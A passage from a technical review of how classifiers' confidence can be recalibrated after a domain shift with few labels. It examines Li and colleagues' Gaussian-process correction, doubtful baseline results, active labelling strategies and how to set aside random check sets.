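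Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *$TCP_\alpha$*, trained a small extra network on the last-layer features of a fixed classifier that identifies the raga, or melodic framework, in recordings of Indian art music. Its training target was 1 for correct predictions and less than 0.5 for wrong ones. In the original domain, rejecting the 8% of predictions with the lowest scores raised the classifier's macro-F1, an accuracy measure that weights all classes equally, from 0.89 to 0.98. On a second collection of recordings, the scores separated right from wrong predictions well only after the extra network was fine-tuned with labels for 5% of the examples. The classifier itself did not change, so a fixed network's features can remain informative in a new domain even when their link to mistakes has to be relearned. Singh and colleagues aim only to rank predictions, and their scores are not probabilities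 that a user could compare with a break-even threshold.

### One process per layer

Operational calibration uses only the last hidden layer, where information about the type of scanner may already have disappeared. *Semantic-Aware Gaussian Process Calibration with Structured Layerwise Kernels for Deep Neural Networks* (Lee and Kim, 2025) uses several layers. Each layer has a local Gaussian process that computes a correction from that layer's features. A joint kernel links these processes, and the model also includes a noise term.

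They object that earlier methods use a single Gaussian process for the whole network, which treats it as a black box and ignores how overconfidence builds up from layer to layer. They add that nobody had systematically compared the earlier residual methods, whose description matches RED, with established corrections such as temperature scaling.

The most general joint kernel estimates how strongly every pair of layers is related, which becomes expensive with many examples or features. Lee and Kim therefore also consider a cheaper form that adds one kernel per layer:

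$$k(x,x') = \sum_{l} k_l\big(z^{(l)}, z'^{(l)}\big),$$

where $z^{(l)}$ is the feature vector of input $x$ at layer $l$. Under this kernel, two images are similar if they resemble each other at any layer. If an early layer responds to the grain of portable X-rays and the last layer does not, the sum can still group the portable images together and correct them separately.

The drawback is a larger number of settings. The kernel has a variance and a length scale for each of five layers, plus the noise, and 48 labels cannot reliably determine these eleven numbers. Lee and Kim found the same sensitivity to settings in a much simpler method, which sorts predictions into bins and gives each bin's accuracy a beta prior. With a tenth of a set of radar images, changing one parameter of that prior from 1 to 0.1 reduced the expected calibration error from 0.30 to 0.06.

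## What the Gaussian-process correction achieved in six test domains

Li and colleagues tested their method on six domain shifts, using networks that were standard when they published in 2020. The largest network had about ten million parameters. They split the data from each deployment domain into a pool for labelling and a test set.

| Deployment domain | Network | Training domain | Accuracy before and after the move | Pool | Test set |
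|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| USPS (postal digits) | LeNet-5 | MNIST (handwritten digits) | 96.9% → 68.0% | 900 | 900 |
| Film reviews from 2004 | Recurrent network | Film reviews from 2002 | 99.0% → 83.4% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| STL-10 (larger photographs) | ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 93.2% → 47.1% | 5,000 | 3,000 |
| Cropped CIFAR-100 | VGG-19 | CIFAR-100 | 72.0% → 63.6% | 5,000 | 5,000 |
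| Pascal VOC photographs | ResNet-50 | Caltech-256 photographs | 99.2% → 73.2% | 480 | 120 |
| Down-sampled ImageNet | Inception-v3 | ImageNet | 77.5% → 45.3% | 5,000 | 5,000 |

The researchers created two of the shifts by randomly cropping CIFAR-100 images and lowering the resolution of ImageNet images. The other four come from existing datasets. All six networks were overconfident in their new domains. Between 15% and 49% of their predictions with confidence above 0.9 were wrong.

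### Brier scores with the whole pool labelled

In the first experiment, the method received labels for the entire pool, so the results give little indication of how well it would work at a hospital with only fifty labeled biopsies.

The table compares the method with the raw confidence and with two alternative corrections, a constant and a random forest. The constant is the simplest possible correction. It gives every prediction a confidence equal to the classifier's accuracy in the deployment domain, so its Brier score is $\text{acc}(1-\text{acc})$. Li and colleagues did not include this comparison, but it follows from their accuracy figures. Their random forest averages ten decision trees that predict the correction from the same features as the Gaussian process.

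| Deployment domain | Raw confidence | Constant | Random forest | Gaussian process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USPS | 0.207 | 0.218 | 0.126 | 0.114 |
| Film reviews | 0.203 | 0.138 | 0.107 | 0.102 |
| STL-10 | 0.474 | 0.249 | 0.121 | 0.101 |
| Cropped CIFAR-100 | 0.216 | 0.232 | 0.162 | 0.158 |
| Pascal VOC | 0.226 | 0.196 | 0.204 | 0.179 |
| Down-sampled ImageNet | 0.192 | 0.248 | 0.167 | 0.161 |

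The Gaussian process has the lowest score in every row. Much of its largest improvement, from 0.474 to 0.101 on STL-10, was possible without a Gaussian process, because the raw confidence there was far worse than a constant. Assigning the measured accuracy, 0.471, to every prediction would have achieved 60% of the improvement.

The rest of the improvement required separating right predictions from wrong ones. By the Brier decomposition, a method scores lower than the constant confidence only if its resolution exceeds its reliability error. The Gaussian-process correction scored lower in all six domains, so the networks' features contained information about where the mistakes were.

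The evidence is weakest for Pascal VOC, where the method beat the constant by only 0.017 on 120 test images. Accuracy measured on 120 images has a standard error of about four percentage points, which is enough to move the constant's score by 0.02.

STL-10 may be an unusually easy case for the correction. It has a monkey class where CIFAR-10 has a frog class, and it numbers the classes in a different order. If the researchers compared class numbers instead of names, nearly every image in four of the ten classes would count as wrong, and 78% accuracy on the other six would give the reported 47% overall. A correction based on features could easily learn that the network is always wrong about birds, for example. This is a guess, because the description of the experiment does not explain how the researchers matched the classes.

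For STL-10, the paper also breaks down the Brier score, which equals uncertainty minus resolution plus reliability error. It reports that the method raised resolution from 0.014 to 0.154 and lowered reliability error from 0.196 to 0.107. With an uncertainty of 0.249, the corrected 0.154 and 0.107 give a Brier score of 0.202, twice the reported 0.101. A reliability error of 0.007 would give 0.102, so 0.107 is probably a misprint.

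### Why the comparison with standard corrections is doubtful

Li and colleagues also fitted several conventional corrections to the same labels and found that these did much worse. The table gives their Brier scores. Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases as the stated confidence rises.

| Deployment domain | Temperature scaling | Platt scaling on the confidence | Isotonic regression | Error rate |
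|---|---|---|---|---|
| USPS | 0.183 | 0.316 | 0.320 | 0.320 |
| Film reviews | 0.185 | 0.641 | 0.655 | 0.166 |
| STL-10 | 0.387 | 0.471 | 0.529 | 0.529 |
| Cropped CIFAR-100 | 0.217 | 0.359 | 0.364 | 0.364 |
| Pascal VOC | 0.556 | 0.789 | 0.925 | 0.268 |
| Down-sampled ImageNet | 0.191 | 0.546 | 0.334 | 0.547 |

In three rows, the score for isotonic regression equals the error rate to three decimals. A correction that gave every prediction a confidence of 1 would get the same score, because each wrong prediction would add 1 and each right one would add 0.

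A correct isotonic fit could not score this badly. It picks the non-decreasing function with the lowest Brier score on the labelled examples. Constants and the unchanged confidence are both non-decreasing functions, so the fit is at least as good as either on those examples. With 5,000 labels from the same domain, it should be almost as good as either on the test images too, so its score on STL-10 should have been about 0.25 or lower. The 0.925 for Pascal VOC is worse than any constant confidence could score, even 0 for every prediction (0.732).

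Two other scores for STL-10 match constants that make no sense as corrections. The 0.471 for Platt scaling equals the accuracy, which is the score for a confidence of 0 throughout. The 0.387 for temperature scaling is what a constant confidence of 0.1 would score:

$$(0.1-0.471)^2 + 0.471 \times 0.529 = 0.387.$$

With ten classes, dividing the raw scores by an enormous temperature produces exactly this confidence. The paper describes the scaled confidences as all very close to 0.5, but confidences of 0.5 would have scored about 0.25. Minimising log loss should not produce such a high temperature for a network that picks the right class nearly half the time, so something probably went wrong when the researchers fitted or applied these corrections.

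They also tried a version of Platt scaling on the raw scores, which multiplies them by a matrix and adds an intercept for each class. It did well on film reviews (0.125), which have only two classes, but badly on cropped CIFAR-100 (0.253) and ImageNet (0.427). A full matrix and its intercepts have 10,100 parameters for 100 classes and about a million for 1,000. Five thousand labels are too few to fit either, so we can't infer from these failures how well corrections with one or two parameters would work.

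Another comparison used surprise values, which measure how much the network's response to an input differs from its responses to the training data. Three of the five Brier scores reported for this comparison also appear in the isotonic column, two of them one row higher, so some may be copying errors.

A well-fitted correction that rises with the raw confidence should do at least as well as the better of the raw confidence and the constant. The Gaussian process beat the better of those two by 0.148 on STL-10, 0.093 on USPS, 0.058 on cropped CIFAR-100, 0.036 on film reviews, 0.031 on ImageNet and 0.017 on Pascal VOC. These margins are upper limits on its advantage over a well-fitted correction, which would usually improve on both. Later evidence also suggests that this baseline underrates standard corrections. A temperature fitted on only 16 deployment labels lowered the average Brier score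 of Afrin and Shihab's language-model judges by 0.171.

The random forest is a fairer competitor because it used the same features and labels and produced plausible scores. It trailed the Gaussian process by 0.004 to 0.025, but it had only ten trees, and more would probably have reduced the gap. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from using the network's features, while the choice of a Gaussian process seems to contribute less, and less certainly. Support-vector regression, which here could fit only a linear function of the features, did worse than the constant on film reviews and Pascal VOC but beat the random forest on STL-10.

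### Results with a tenth of the labels

The second experiment is closer to the hospital's problem. The method selected only 10% of each pool for labelling. Li and colleagues then counted the right and wrong test predictions whose confidence exceeded the threshold, and averaged the counts over ten runs. The next table gives these averages for a threshold of 0.9, before and after the correction. The last two columns are calculated from them.

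| Deployment domain | Labels | Right, above 0.9 | Wrong, above 0.9 | Error rate above 0.9 | Share of test set above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| USPS | 90 | 417 → 141.9 | 74 → 2.5 | 15.1% → 1.7% | 54.6% → 16.0% |
| Film reviews | 100 | 482 → 261.3 | 106 → 12.0 | 18.0% → 4.4% | 58.8% → 27.3% |
| STL-10 | 500 | 1,314 → 424.0 | 1,263 → 9.4 | 49.0% → 2.2% | 85.9% → 14.4% |
| Cropped CIFAR-100 | 500 | 772 → 142.8 | 280 → 9.3 | 26.6% → 6.1% | 21.0% → 3.0% |
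| Pascal VOC | 48 | 46 → 26.9 | 10 → 2.0 | 17.9% → 6.9% | 46.7% → 24.1% |
| Down-sampled ImageNet | 500 | 801 → 554.1 | 137 → 40.2 | 14.6% → 6.8% | 18.8% → 11.9% |

According to the paper's abstract, the method eliminated about 71% to 97% of high-confidence errors in difficult tasks. Those figures refer to the last three rows, where the correction also withheld 82% of the correct predictions above the threshold for cropped CIFAR-100, 42% for Pascal VOC and 31% for ImageNet.

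The correction avoids mistakes but also gives up some right predictions, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how harmful a mistake is. At a break-even threshold of 0.9, a mistake loses nine times what a right prediction gains, so avoiding one mistake is worth giving up as many as nine right predictions. The correction gave up fewer than four per mistake avoided in every domain. It would have turned a user's overall loss into an overall gain in all six domains. On ImageNet, for example, the number of right predictions minus nine times the number of mistakes rose from $801 - 9 \times 137 = -432$ to $554.1 - 9 \times 40.2 = +192$.

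After the correction, predictions with confidence above 0.9 had error rates below 10% in all six domains, as they should if the confidence is calibrated.

Li and colleagues expected fewer correct predictions above the threshold because accuracy had dropped in the new domains. They call the method conservative and report that it becomes less so with more labels. It may be conservative partly because the truncation formula pulls confidence towards one half for inputs far from any labelled example.

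The method does more than lower confidence. On film reviews, the number of correct predictions above a confidence threshold of 0.8 rose from 512 to 552.9, while the number of wrong ones fell from 118 to 39.9.

The Pascal VOC figures need particular caution because the average number of right predictions is 26.9 at both thresholds, while the number of wrong ones falls from 5.2 at 0.8 to 2.0 at 0.9. If the figures are correct, no right prediction ever had a corrected confidence between 0.8 and 0.9. That is possible with 120 images, but the repeated 26.9 may also be a copying error.

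### Would a higher threshold have done the same?

On ImageNet, the correction reduced the number of predictions with confidence above 0.9 from 938 to 594, and the mistakes among them from 137 to 40.2. A user could also avoid mistakes without the correction, by raising the threshold on raw confidence until only 594 predictions passed. The experiment does not include this comparison, so it does not separate the effect of accepting fewer predictions from the effect of choosing better ones.

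In the published counts for film reviews, 588 predictions had a raw confidence above 0.9, and 106 of them were wrong. After the correction, 592.8 predictions had a confidence above 0.8, and 39.9 of them were wrong. A user who accepts the predictions above these thresholds therefore accepts almost the same number in both cases, but makes fewer than half as many mistakes with the correction.

In that domain, about 19% of the predictions with a network confidence above 0.8 were wrong, compared with about 13% of the rest, so raising the raw confidence threshold would not have helped. With 100 labels, the correction restored some of the confidence score's ability to separate correct predictions from wrong ones.

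The counts also allow a bound on how much a higher raw-confidence threshold could have helped on ImageNet. Of the 487 predictions with raw confidence between 0.8 and 0.9, 128 (26%) were wrong. If the error rate is no higher than this anywhere above 0.9, raising the threshold until 344 more predictions drop out removes at most $0.26 \times 344 \approx 90$ mistakes and leaves at least 47. If the raw confidence carried no information above 0.9, about 87 would remain. The corrected confidence left 40.2, so it did better than a higher threshold, though perhaps not by much.

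The same bound is inconclusive for the other four domains. On STL-10, raw confidence was nearly uninformative: the error rate was 49% for predictions with confidence above 0.9 and 53% overall, so a higher threshold would probably have helped little. On USPS, cropped CIFAR-100 and Pascal VOC, a higher raw threshold might have done as well as the correction.

When the domain has not changed, raw confidence can separate right predictions from wrong ones better than more complex scores do. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and compared ways of deciding which predictions to accept. A random wrong prediction had lower confidence than a random right one 92.3% of the time. The distance between an input's features and the average features of its predicted class ranked such pairs correctly 82.2% of the time, and a score that combined distance, confidence and entropy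 (a measure of how evenly the probability is spread over the classes) did so 88.1% of the time.

Gogulapati then looked for thresholds that were statistically guaranteed to keep the error rate of accepted predictions below 5%. With 1,000 labelled images, entropy alone accepted 84.8% of the test set and the combined score accepted 80.6%. With 250, neither the combined score nor distance alone could guarantee the 5% limit. The study used one network and one training run. Its distance score doesn't use information about where mistakes occur, whereas the Gaussian process learns this from labels.

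Raw confidence is a weaker baseline after a change of domain. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) studied classifiers that can abstain, and included a cancer-detection dataset whose test images came from a different hospital system. As the shift grew more severe, selecting predictions by confidence fell further short of ideal selection. Temperature scaling improved calibration but did not narrow this gap.

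Other selection rules can do better under shift. *Know When to Abstain* (2025) reports that rules based on likelihood ratios beat every baseline tested on shifted versions of ImageNet, both for the large pretrained networks CLIP and EVA and for an ordinary ResNet-50. A full test of operational calibration would compare it with these rules when each method accepts the same number of predictions.

### The loss due to confidence error

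To include the cost of mistakes, Li and colleagues define a second measure, the loss due to confidence error. It is the difference between the gain a user would get from perfect knowledge and the gain the user actually gets, averaged over all $N$ predictions. With perfect knowledge, the user acts on every right prediction, gains 1 each time, and never acts on a wrong one. Two kinds of event therefore add to the loss:

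$$\text{LCE} = \frac{(\text{right predictions withheld}) + u \times (\text{wrong predictions acted on})}{N}.$$

For ImageNet with $u = 9$, the network classified about 2,265 of 5,000 test images correctly. The raw confidence withheld 1,464 correct predictions and let through 137 wrong ones, giving a loss of $(1464 + 9 \times 137)/5000 = 0.54$. The correction reduced the loss to 0.41.

The paper reports 0.054 and 0.041 instead. Its values for most of the other domains are also smaller than the definition gives by a factor of $1+u$, which is 10 at a threshold of 0.9 and 5 at 0.8. This factor cancels in ratios, so the table shows the loss after correction as a fraction of the loss with raw confidence. For comparison, it also shows the loss for a user who never acts on a prediction. That loss equals the classifier's accuracy, because the user loses the benefit of every correct prediction.

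| Deployment domain | Threshold 0.8, corrected | Threshold 0.8, never acting | Threshold 0.9, corrected | Threshold 0.9, never acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USPS | 0.62 | 0.95 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| Film reviews | 0.56 | 1.03 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| STL-10 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Cropped CIFAR-100 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Pascal VOC | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Down-sampled ImageNet | 0.84 | 1.04 | 0.76 | 0.84 |

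The correction reduced the loss in every domain, and always by more than never acting on the classifier's predictions would have. At a threshold of 0.9, however, never acting would have achieved at least two thirds of the reduction in every domain. On STL-10, the correction cut the loss by 89%, and never acting would have cut it by 87%. The correction looks better at a threshold of 0.8, where it reduced the loss by 44% on film reviews and 16% on ImageNet, while never acting would have slightly increased the loss on both.

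The row for cropped CIFAR-100 assumes an accuracy of 39% because all four printed losses for that domain imply it. The paper reports 63.6% elsewhere. The experiment with a tenth of the labels may have used a harsher crop than the experiment with the full pool.

The measure's name is slightly misleading, because perfectly calibrated confidence can still have a large loss. In the X-ray example, the calibrated confidence of 0.7 for every image gives a loss of 0.7 per image at a threshold of 0.8, because the user never acts. The measure also leaves out the time a physician spends reviewing the withheld images.

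### Correcting confidence or fine-tuning

Fine-tuning failed in three domains even with the whole pool: cropped CIFAR-100, Pascal VOC and ImageNet. Li and colleagues say their method eliminated 71% to 97% of high-confidence errors in these domains with about a tenth of the labels that fine-tuning would need "to barely work". They never found how many labels fine-tuning would need there, so the true fraction could be smaller than a tenth.

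For the two artificial shifts, a supplier that has the original training images could retrain the network on cropped or shrunken copies of them, without any new labels. The hospital that bought its classifier does not have those images, and it would not usually know the cause of a natural shift so precisely.

Fine-tuning worked in the other three domains. On USPS, accuracy kept rising until all 900 labels were used. On film reviews, where it can reverse predictions, the correction improved results faster than fine-tuning.

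On STL-10, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 47.1% to about 79%, but accuracy stopped improving after roughly 3,000 labels. From that point, using the remaining labels to correct the confidence lowered the Brier score more than further fine-tuning did. A user with thousands of labels should therefore fine-tune first, since a correction alone leaves more than half of the predictions wrong.

It may be easier to learn when the old classifier is right than to learn the classes themselves. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) constructs an example in which the old classifier's probability of being right falls steadily along one feature. A small model can learn that trend from few labels, whereas a flexible classifier retrained on the same labels may fit random errors in them and become overconfident. This favours correction over retraining when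 the old classifier still works in some recognisable region, but correction would not help if the mistakes followed no simple pattern.

*Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) combined the two approaches in a classifier that flags unsafe content. After the data drifted, fine-tuning on 480 labels raised the share of unsafe items it caught by 6.3 percentage points. But in four of five runs, the fine-tuned classifier blocked too many harmless items to meet the standard it had met before the drift. With 300 fresh labels and a refitted probe (a small model that estimates whether the classifier is right), it met the standard in all five runs.

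### Stated limits and later work

Li and colleagues note that their method has several limits besides doing no better than temperature scaling on systematic errors. It does little to reduce the loss when the penalty for mistakes is small, because a user should then accept nearly every prediction anyway. In their experiments, this happened at $u \le 0.11$, or a threshold of 0.1. They left more realistic cost models and the theory of how quickly the method learns from labels to future work. Each task took only 3.5 to 50 seconds to compute.

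No independent team appears to have published a replication of these experiments or a test of the method on newer networks. All six networks were overconfident above 0.9, so the results also don't show how the method would perform on a network such as ConvNeXt, which can be underconfident.

The most similar work on newer models is *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (Miao, Cho and Ungar, 2026), which tested seven-billion-parameter language models on multiple-choice questions. A small network uses a model's internal activations to predict the difference between correctness and stated probability, which the Gaussian process also estimates. Adding the predicted difference to the probabilities roughly halved the expected calibration error on average. The error fell by a similar amount, 49%, on four sets of questions that the small network was not trained on.

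This supports the idea that a fixed model's features can reveal errors in its confidence, including on unfamiliar questions. It doesn't show whether a correction can be learned from few labels, because the small network needed 8,400 to 10,000 labelled questions. The network also predicts a correction for every answer option, so it can change the chosen answer. In one model, the middle layers worked better than the last ones, so operational calibration might also benefit from using an earlier layer.

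Features may also add little information beyond the classifier's confidence. That study of unsafe content also tested a probe that read only this confidence. On the study's measure of adherence, the probe stayed within 5.1 percentage points of one that read the classifier's internal states, and it sometimes scored higher.

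## Choosing which examples to label, and keeping some for checking

A small random sample can miss the inputs that most need a correction. If 4% of a hospital's X-rays come from portable machines, a random sample of fifty X-rays includes two portable images on average, and none 13% of the time. The user can instead choose examples whose labels are likely to change a decision. However, the chosen examples no longer represent the deployment domain, which makes it harder to tell whether the correction worked.

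### Labelling near the break-even threshold

After labelling the centre of each cluster, Li and colleagues repeatedly label the input with the smallest value of

$$\frac{|\hat c(x) - \lambda|}{\sigma(x)},$$

where $\hat c(x)$ is the current corrected confidence, $\sigma(x)$ its standard deviation and $\lambda$ the break-even threshold.

Suppose $\lambda = 0.8$. An input with an estimate of 0.78 and a deviation of 0.3 scores $0.02/0.3 = 0.07$. A second input with an estimate of 0.50 and a deviation of 0.7 scores $0.30/0.7 = 0.43$. The user labels the first input, because the decision not to act on it is less certain.

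The score measures how doubtful a decision is but not how much would be lost if it were wrong. For example, if one input has an estimate of 0.78 with a deviation of 0.05 and another has an estimate of 0.60 with a deviation of 0.28, their scores are 0.40 and 0.71, so the user again labels the first. But the first input's true probability is unlikely to be far above 0.8, so acting on it could gain little. Under a normal approximation, learning the second input's true probability would be worth about three times as much as learning the first's.

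The deviations of 0.3 and 0.7 only illustrate the arithmetic. The method cuts its distributions off at 0 and 1, so no deviation can exceed 0.29. The next table gives the scores calculated from the printed formulas for inputs with a stated confidence of 0.95, when only the cluster's centre is labelled.

| Distance from the centre, in length scales | Score if the centre was right | Score if the centre was wrong |
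|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.02 | 3.86 |
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 1.66 |
| 1 | 0.87 | 1.12 |
| Very far | 0.93 | 0.93 |

The user therefore labels examples close to centres that the classifier got right. If the classifier got a cluster's centre wrong, that cluster gets no more labels while lower scores remain elsewhere. This quickly finds predictions that are safe to act on, but it can drop a good cluster after one unlucky label. Even if the classifier is right on 80% of a cluster, it still gets the centre wrong one time in five. This may be another reason the corrected confidences were so conservative in the six test domains, though the released program may not follow the printed formulas exactly.

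Li and colleagues also tried general strategies from active learning, the field that studies which examples to label when training a model. These strategies chose inputs by uncertainty, density or disagreement between models. None reliably improved label efficiency, and the results depended heavily on the first inputs labelled, the network and the data. However, combining uncertainty with how serious a mistake would be helped reduce confident errors. Li and colleagues report no comparison with labelling the same number of randomly chosen inputs, so we can't tell from their results with a tenth of the labels how much the labelling rule contributed.

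### Thompson sampling over groups

Ji and colleagues choose groups of predictions instead of single inputs, using a method called Thompson sampling. To find the class on which the classifier is least accurate, they repeat these steps:

1. Draw one random accuracy for each predicted class from its current beta distribution.
2. Pick the class with the lowest draw.
3. Label a random example from that class and update its distribution.

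Suppose the classifier was right on five of ten labelled examples in class A and on both labelled examples in class B. With uniform priors, the posteriors for its accuracy are Beta(6, 6) and Beta(3, 1). A random draw from B's posterior is lower than one from A's 15% of the time, so B still gets some labels in case the two correct predictions were luck. If the classifier had been right on all twenty of twenty labelled examples in class B, B's draw would be lower about once in 2,000 times.

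The table shows the share of each test set that had to be labeled to identify the least accurate class. Both columns use the classifier's stated confidence as a prior.

| Dataset | Random labelling | Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 83.4% | 24.9% |
| ImageNet | 94.7% | 9.3% |
| SVHN | 89.8% | 82.8% |
| 20 Newsgroups | 55.4% | 16.9% |
| DBpedia | 7.6% | 11.6% |

The saving on ImageNet is so large because it has 1,000 classes, and random labelling wastes most of its labels on classes that are clearly not the worst. Even there, Thompson sampling needed 9.3% of the test set, which is 4,650 labels. The fewest it needed on any dataset was about 1,270, for 20 Newsgroups, so a user with 200 labels can't get these savings.

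Thompson sampling helped much less with estimating the accuracy of every class. For this task, the user labels an example from the group where one more label should reduce the total uncertainty most. With two labels per class, the error fell from 5.1 to 3.4 percentage points on SVHN but rose from 15.0 to 15.3 on CIFAR-100. The best number of labels for a group is proportional to $\sqrt{p\,\theta(1-\theta)}$, where $p$ is the group's share of the data and $\theta$ is the classifier's accuracy on it. If two groups are the same size, one with an accuracy of 0.5 should get only 1.25 times as many labels as one with an accuracy of 0.8. An even split is therefore close to the best one, unless the classifier is almost always right on some groups.

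With 100 labels, choosing bins by Thompson sampling reduced the average error in estimates of calibration error from 41% to 22% of the true value on ImageNet, but raised it from 22% to 29% on 20 Newsgroups.

### Why chosen labels mislead

Suppose a classifier is right on 95% of 800 easy inputs and 60% of 200 hard ones, so its overall accuracy is 88%. To correct its confidence, a user labels ten of the easy inputs and forty of the hard ones. On average, 33.5 of those fifty predictions are right, which gives an estimated accuracy of 67%.

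Reweighting removes this bias. Each easy label represents 80 inputs and each hard label represents five, so the weighted estimate is $(9.5 \times 80 + 24 \times 5)/1000 = 0.88$. However, its standard error is about 0.057, compared with 0.046 for fifty random labels, because only ten labels cover the easy 80% of the data. The best split for measuring overall accuracy would be about 32 easy and 18 hard, with a standard error of 0.039. A split that is useful for correcting confidence can therefore be a poor one for checking it.

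More labels do not cure selection bias. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?*, analyse a user who compares two ways of making predictions on $m$ labelled inputs and keeps the one that looks better. If the better one has a true advantage $\Delta$, selection adds a bias $b$ and single comparisons have standard deviation $s$, the user chooses wrongly with probability

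$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\sqrt m\,(\Delta+b)}{s}\right).$$

With $\Delta = 0.05$, $b = -0.08$ and $s = 0.5$, this probability rises from 62% with 25 labels to 88% with 400. The same could happen if someone compares the original and corrected confidence only on inputs near the threshold.

### Active testing

Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, developed a general way to choose labels for measuring a fixed model and then remove the bias. The user draws each example at random but gives some a higher probability than others. Let $\ell_m$ be the loss of the example drawn at step $m$ (for accuracy, 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise). Let $r_m$ be the probability that this example would have had if all remaining examples were equally likely, divided by its actual probability. The estimate from $M$ labels out of $N$ examples is

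$$\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M} v_m\,\ell_m, \qquad v_m = 1+(r_m-1)\,\frac{N-M}{N-m}.$$

If all remaining examples are equally likely to be selected, every weight $v_m$ is 1 and the estimate is the plain average. An example with twice the usual probability of selection gets about half the weight. Reweighting works only if every remaining example has some chance of selection, so it cannot correct for Li and colleagues' rule, which always selects the input with the lowest score.

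The best probabilities are proportional to the losses, which the user doesn't know in advance. Kossen and colleagues estimate the losses with a second model, such as an ensemble of networks. For image classifiers trained on full-sized datasets, active testing needed about a quarter as many labels as random sampling on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), and about half as many on CIFAR-100.

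They advise against using the classifier's own uncertainty for this purpose. With a network trained on only 250 clothing images, it did worse than choosing examples at random. Networks that are overconfident in a new domain make confident mistakes, and these cause the problem. In a pool of 1,000 examples with a budget of 50 labels, the classifier may be so confident in a wrong prediction that the example has only a tenth of the usual probability of being drawn at the first step. The user will rarely draw that example, but when they do, it has a weight of 9.6 and raises the estimated error rate by 0.19.

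The hospital cannot train an ensemble without the supplier's data. It could estimate the probability of a mistake from the corrected confidence, with a minimum probability for every image.

In *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (2026), Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues found that random labelling beat this kind of reweighting on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, probably because their second model predicted the losses poorly. Their own method also uses predictions from a separate, stronger model, which require no expert labelling. It calculates the loss the classifier would have if those predictions were true, then corrects the result with the expert labels. This beat random labelling in every image test except one, where the two were about equal. They also describe an earlier alternative, *Active Surrogate Estimators* (2022), which uses the second model to estimate all the missing losses.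 That can work well with very few labels, but any error in the second model's predictions carries over into the estimate.

Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, divide the examples into groups, sample each group in proportion to its size, and favour likely mistakes within it. With fifty labels on breast-cancer data, reweighting without grouping had an efficiency of 0.92 relative to random labelling. The combined method reached 1.65, so its fifty labels were as useful as about 82 random ones. On MNIST, with 100 labels, the combined method's efficiency was 8.97. The classifier was wrong on only 1% of those images, so a random sample of 100 contains one mistake on average. Grouping does not always help. With 80 labels on another digit dataset, reweighting without it was more efficient than the combined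 method (3.44 against 2.20).

All these studies tested classifiers on ordinary test data, where low confidence is a fairly good sign of a mistake. The savings could shrink or disappear after a shift that breaks this link.

### What a random check set can tell

The simplest safeguard is to label some examples at random, keep them out of the correction and use them only to judge it. This requires no second model and no weights, and it works for any measure the user cares about. Hoeffding's inequality states how far an average of $n$ independent values between 0 and 1 can stray from its true mean:

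$$P\big(|\text{estimate}-\text{truth}| \ge \varepsilon\big) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

Setting the right side to 0.05 gives $\varepsilon = \sqrt{\ln 40/(2n)}$. With 100 labels in the check set, the measured accuracy is therefore within about 0.14 of the true accuracy with 95% probability. The same margin holds for the Brier score, because every squared error lies between 0 and 1. A margin of 0.05 requires 738 labels.

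Hoeffding's inequality covers the worst case, so other intervals are often narrower. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* recommends setting cautious confidence thresholds with methods such as the Clopper–Pearson interval, which uses exact binomial probabilities. If 90 of 100 predictions are right, that interval runs from 0.82 to 0.95.

A user who acts only on confident predictions mainly needs to know how many of those predictions are wrong. If 30% of predictions pass the threshold, a random check set of 100 contains only about thirty of them. With a threshold of 0.9, fewer than 10% of accepted predictions should be wrong, and showing this with 95% confidence requires all thirty to be right. If the user instead draws all 100 check labels from the accepted predictions, up to four can be wrong. However, this check set includes no predictions below the threshold,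 so it can't show how many correct predictions the correction withholds.

A check set compares two confidences better than it measures either one, because it scores both on the same examples. Suppose the stated confidence is 0.9, the corrected confidence is 0.7 and the true accuracy is 0.7. The correction improves the Brier score by 0.04 on average, with a standard error of 0.018 for 100 labels. A check set of that size is therefore just large enough to detect an error of 0.2 in the stated confidence, but a much smaller error would go unnoticed.

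Expected calibration error is a poor choice for such a small check set. Ji and colleagues found that the usual estimate was far too high for a CIFAR-100 classifier when computed from 100 randomly chosen labeled examples. The measure takes the absolute gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, so gaps due to chance don't cancel. For example, if ten bins each contain ten predictions made with confidence 0.8, and each prediction is right with probability 0.8, the true calibration error is zero but the estimate still averages about 0.10.

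### Dividing 200 labels

The best split depends on how flexible the correction is. The table compares three ways to split 200 labels. The third column gives the expected increase in log loss from estimating a single intercept, and the fourth shows how few labels each cluster gets when a Gaussian process uses 20 clusters.

| For correcting | For checking | Added log loss, one intercept | Labels per cluster | Margin of the check |
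|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 150 | 0.010 | 2.5 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.005 | 5 | 0.14 |
| 150 | 50 | 0.003 | 7.5 | 0.19 |

Someone who fits only a penalised intercept gains little from more than 50 labels and can use the rest for checking. Corrections that vary with the input need more labels and more checking, since they can go wrong in more ways. For these, an even split between fitting and checking is a reasonable start.

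One workable plan is to draw the 100 check examples at random first, so that later choices can't influence them. The user then labels 50 more random examples to fit the intercept, and the last 50 near the threshold to fit the Gaussian process. If the Gaussian process does no better than the intercept on the check set, the user keeps the intercept. Picking the best of many corrections would inflate its score on the check set, so the user should settle on two or three candidates in advance.

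If all 200 labeled examples were chosen at random, cross-validation can use each one for both fitting and checking the correction. The user splits the examples into five parts, fits the correction on four, tests it on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been used for testing. This does not work for examples chosen near the threshold, because every part would have the same bias.

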